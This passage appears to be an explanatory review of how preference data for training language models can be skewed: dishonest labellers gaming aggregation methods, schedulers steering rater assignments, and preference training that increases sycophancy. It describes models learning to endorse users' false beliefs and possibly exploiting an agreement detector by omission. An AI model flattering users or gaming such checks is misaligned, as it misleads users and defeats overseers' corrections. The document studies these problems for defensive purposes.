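In the paper's setup, k labellers each compare n fixed pairs of answers. Every labeller has a true reward function, which measures how much they like each answer, and cares about how the finished model behaves. A dishonest labeller picks a false reward function and answers all the comparisons as if it were the true one. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can increase their average satisfaction with the finished model by answering dishonestly, whatever the other labellers report. It is ε-strategyproof if dishonesty can increase that satisfaction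 by at most ε.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two recent methods for combining diverse preferences fail this test. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, aims to maximise the labellers' average satisfaction. In their counterexample, with names added for the features, one labeller cares only about brevity and another only about sources. The model can adopt a balanced style, which scores 0.5 on both, or a terse style, which scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for sources. The labeller who cares about brevity pretends to dislike sources as much as they like brevity.

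| | Balanced style | Terse style | Style the method picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total satisfaction if both are honest | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 | Balanced |
| Total satisfaction according to the false report | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 | Terse |

The lie raises the dishonest labeller's satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the other labeller's from 0.5 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which a single labeller ruins the model for nearly everyone by claiming to care a lot about a feature that matters to nobody.

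A strategyproof training method removes the incentive completely, but the resulting model may satisfy labellers far less. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any such method achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the average satisfaction that the best model would provide. That is a third with three labellers and 1% with 100. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. If a training method follows one labeller, everyone else may hate the outcome, and if it chooses between two fixed options, everyone may dislike both.

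The median escapes this result in the warning example because the raters' wishes have a simple form: each has one favourite strength and likes the warning less the further it is from that. The theorem applies when people may have any preferences at all. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore restrict the problem and propose an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of values that makes the observed choices most probable):

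1. Fit a separate reward function to each labeller's choices, with a weight for each feature.
2. Work out a range of weights that is consistent with each labeller's choices, since a limited number of comparisons can't determine them exactly.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers, and do this for every combination of weights within those ranges.
4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable of the resulting medians.

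The guarantees require each labeller's satisfaction to be a weighted sum of known features. The model must also be able to change each feature without affecting the others, so that it could, for example, add sources without becoming longer. That is a strong assumption about language. The comparisons also have to cover the ways the finished model might behave. Under these assumptions, a labeller's gain from pretending is, with high probability, at most a constant times

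κ √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

where d is the number of features, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and κ is larger when the labeller's comparisons cover the possible behaviours poorly. Four times as many comparisons per labeller halve the possible gain.

The upper limit on how far the model falls short of the best one has two parts. If k labellers each provide n comparisons, the first part shrinks in proportion to 1/√k as the developer adds labellers, while the second grows in proportion to k/√n. Doubling the number of labellers without increasing the second part therefore takes about four times as many comparisons from each labeller, or eight times as many in total.

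With plenty of data, the algorithm resembles a majority vote on each feature. If more than half the labellers want more sources, the model provides as many as it can, however strongly the others object. Exaggeration can't change the result because it doesn't change which side a labeller is on. But a minority with a serious reason to care, such as patients who depend on accurate drug doses, gets no extra weight. The proof that the model approaches the best one relies on the median being close to the mean, which may not be true when a few people care far more than the rest.

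Strategyproofness also concerns only whether people report what they want. A therapist who sincerely wants the model to always recommend therapy is honest by this definition, and the algorithm will count that wish like any other. The method can prevent exaggeration, but the developer still has to choose labellers whose wishes should shape the model.

### Honest raters and an interested scheduler

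A stake can affect preference data even when every rater is honest, because the person who decides which answers each rater sees may have one. Suppose a pharmacist is strict about drug advice and relaxed about contracts, while a lawyer is the reverse. If the pharmacist rates the answers about drugs and the lawyer rates those about contracts, more answers will be labeled "unsafe" than if they swap. Companies often have good reasons to match raters to subjects, so this assignment would probably not look odd.

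In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) tested how far a scheduler could push a model in this way. They used existing datasets in which many people had judged the same items, and simulated limited participation by revealing only some of each person's judgements. The scheduler could see people's past judgements and the content of the new items, but not the new judgements. It had to keep each person's workload, the number of raters per item and any demographic quotas fixed. It then assigned people to items so that the predicted total of "unsafe" judgements, or hazard ratings, was as high or as low as possible.

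DICES contains judgements on whether chatbot conversations are safe, and Road contains ratings by 48 people of how hazardous short traffic videos look. The researchers trained a model on the selected judgements and compared it with models trained on assignments that ignored past judgements. The table shows how much the scheduler changed the share of new items that the model flagged as unsafe or highly hazardous.

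| Data | Judgements used for training | Scheduler's aim | Change in flags, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, 350 conversations, one split | 312 | More flags | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| DICES, 350 conversations, another split | 312 | More flags | +5.0 | 0.1 to 12.7 |
| DICES, 990 conversations | 432 | More flags | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| DICES, 990 conversations | 1,296 | More flags | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |
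| Road | 864 | Higher ratings | +12.5 | 8.6 to 16.9 |
| Road | 864 | Lower ratings | −9.5 | −13.7 to −6.0 |

The 63-point change is far from typical. The result for 1,296 judgements is also more uncertain than its interval shows. When Liu and colleagues compared the same scheduling with their original two neutral assignments instead of six further ones, the estimate was −5.5 points. With three raters per item, chance differences between neutral schedules can evidently affect the result as much as deliberate steering. The Road results are more convincing because the scheduler moved the ratings in both directions.

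Because each person rates a fixed number of videos, the scheduler can't exploit people who are strict about everything. Someone who rates every video 10 points too high adds the same amount to the total whichever 18 videos they see. The scheduler therefore needs data on what kind of content each person is strict about. Liu and colleagues confirmed this by keeping each person's past ratings but shuffling which videos they belonged to. The average gap between the models steered up and down was 7.0 points on a 100-point scale with intact histories, and it disappeared with shuffled ones.

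That suggests limiting what the scheduler knows or can decide. Fixing half of the Road assignments in advance, using a rule that ignored judgements, reduced the gap from 7.0 to 2.8 points without any loss of ratings. Quotas for how many videos of each type a person rated helped less, and similar quotas on the chatbot data didn't clearly reduce the gap.

### How preference training increases sycophancy

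Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user says or implies even when it is wrong. Shapira and colleagues work out when preference training makes it worse. They take a prompt x that contains a false belief and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can reveal whether raters favour agreement. For each such pair, let P be the probability that people prefer the agreeing answer. The bias statistic is the average log-odds over these pairs, weighted by how often the original model produces each answer:

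B(x) = average of log(P/(1 − P))

If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, a positive B means that the reward model will give agreeing answers higher scores on average. If the choices fit only roughly, B has to exceed a margin that depends on the error. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons even when B is negative. Suppose nine agreeing answers each beat the correction 60% of the time, and a tenth is so absurd that only 1% of people prefer it to the correction. Agreeing answers then win 54% of the comparisons, but B is about −0.09 because the tenth answer loses so heavily.

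What happens next depends on the optimisation. If the original model agrees with the false belief in a share p of its answers, training changes that share by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers, m₀ is the average among correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Sycophancy increases exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. Under weak optimisation, this just means that agreeing answers have a higher average score. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can be enough.

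For example, suppose every agreeing answer scores 0.2 more than every correcting one, and β is 5. A model that agreed with the false belief 30% of the time will do so 54% of the time after training, while one that started at 1% will reach only 2.7%. Training on biased scores therefore does the most harm where the original model was already unsure.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They used factual prompts in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidate answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the scores favoured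 agreement and fell on the others.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief, where

λ = max(0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀))

In the example, λ is 0.2, which cancels the advantage and keeps the rate at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models no more sycophantic than the original, this correction produces the one closest to the model ordinary training would have produced. A single penalty for all prompts is more practical than one for each prompt.

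The penalty needs a program that can recognise agreement and a way to know that the user's belief is false. Any such program makes mistakes, and training may teach the model to exploit them, for instance by endorsing a belief through what it leaves out. The penalty also doesn't reduce existing sycophancy. It only stops it from rising, so a model that started at 30% sycophancy stays there.

### Do people reward agreement more when they wrote the question?

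Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind, even when they don't share the user's belief, or because they do share it. If shared belief matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues call this the author-coupling conjecture, but they didn't test it.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose people who hold a false belief prefer the agreeing answer 70% of the time, everyone else prefers it 30% of the time, and 20% of the public holds the belief. If the raters are people who expressed the belief in their prompts, the agreeing answer wins 70% of comparisons and B is +0.85. If the raters are random members of the public, it wins 38% and B is −0.49. But if everyone simply rewards kindness, changing the raters makes no difference.

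*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers in three preference datasets were. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Who rated the answers | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
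|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Community Alignment | Recruited annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

The figures for invalid moral claims fit the conjecture, since visitors to Chatbot Arena rate answers to their own prompts, but other figures don't. When a claim was invalid but the user seemed open to correction, the gap was −3.5% in Chatbot Arena and +4.1% in Community Alignment. The datasets also differ in their subjects, instructions and pairs of answers, and much of the preference for agreement occurred when the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these labels, so the conjecture remains open.

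Community Alignment could support a better comparison. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), its annotators first rated answers to prompts they were given and then wrote their own prompts. A researcher could compare the same people's choices in both stages, though the prompts would differ. A cleaner comparison would have each prompt's author and a stranger rate the same pair of answers.

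Replacing the raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rules for 20 values that seemed likely to reward sycophancy, such as supportiveness. Models trained on rules that emphasised a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for rules that emphasised its opposite.

### Raters whose judgement changes as they work

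Many raters can also share a bias because they work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress could make raters prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. They have no data on this yet, but they describe how to look for the effect.

Suppose 20% of labels come from raters under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. An even split becomes 53% in favour of the comforting answer, and the gap between the two answers' scores becomes 0.12. More raters won't remove that shift. If raters work in groups of 200 and their judgements correlate at 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones.

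With timestamps and rater identifiers, a developer can check whether preferences drift during a session, whether raters change together after an event such as a new rubric, and whether shifts occur only on distressing subjects. The developer must first account for changes in the prompts and models. Drift that fades after a break suggests fatigue, while drift that starts with a new pay rule suggests that raters have a stake in the answers. Tired raters paid per task may be affected by both.

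Some inconsistency in ratings has neither of these causes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined 44 cases in which a person gave different scores to the same answer to the same prompt. It attributed 57% of them to content that gave people no basis for a stable preference. One person scored an answer that merely repeated the prompt at 47 on one occasion and 1 on another.

Outsiders can audit only the finished model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose testing it with 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and collecting at least five answers to each. If strained raters shaped the model, it should comfort users unusually quickly and redirect them less often, but only on the distressing prompts. This pattern wouldn't show that the raters caused it, because a company might have designed the model to behave that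 way.

### What a development team can do

The simplest precaution is to have different people write the prompts and rate the answers. The drawback is that the prompt writer often knows best whether an answer helped. Before seeing any answers, the writer can give the rater a short note about what they needed. Having both people rate a few hundred of the same pairs would show whether the separation changes the ratings.

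The team should also record, with each rater's labels, the rater's profession and employer and whether they would gain if the model recommended a product or service. Raters may leave things out, so these records can't prove that a rater has no stake. The team should record who assigned each item and what that person knew about past ratings, and should assign at least half of the items at random.

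The team can use these records to compare groups with opposed stakes. Suppose that in 80% of pairs therapists prefer the answer that recommends therapy, while employees of a company that sells a self-help app prefer it in 40%. If each group leans towards its own interest, the rate for disinterested raters would probably be somewhere between the two. The midpoint may be a poor estimate of that rate, because the two stakes may not be equally strong. The team can use the pairs on which both groups agree and send the rest to raters with neither interest. About 50 independent labels from each group would be enough to detect a gap of 40 points, but a gap of 5 points would take about 1,500 from each.
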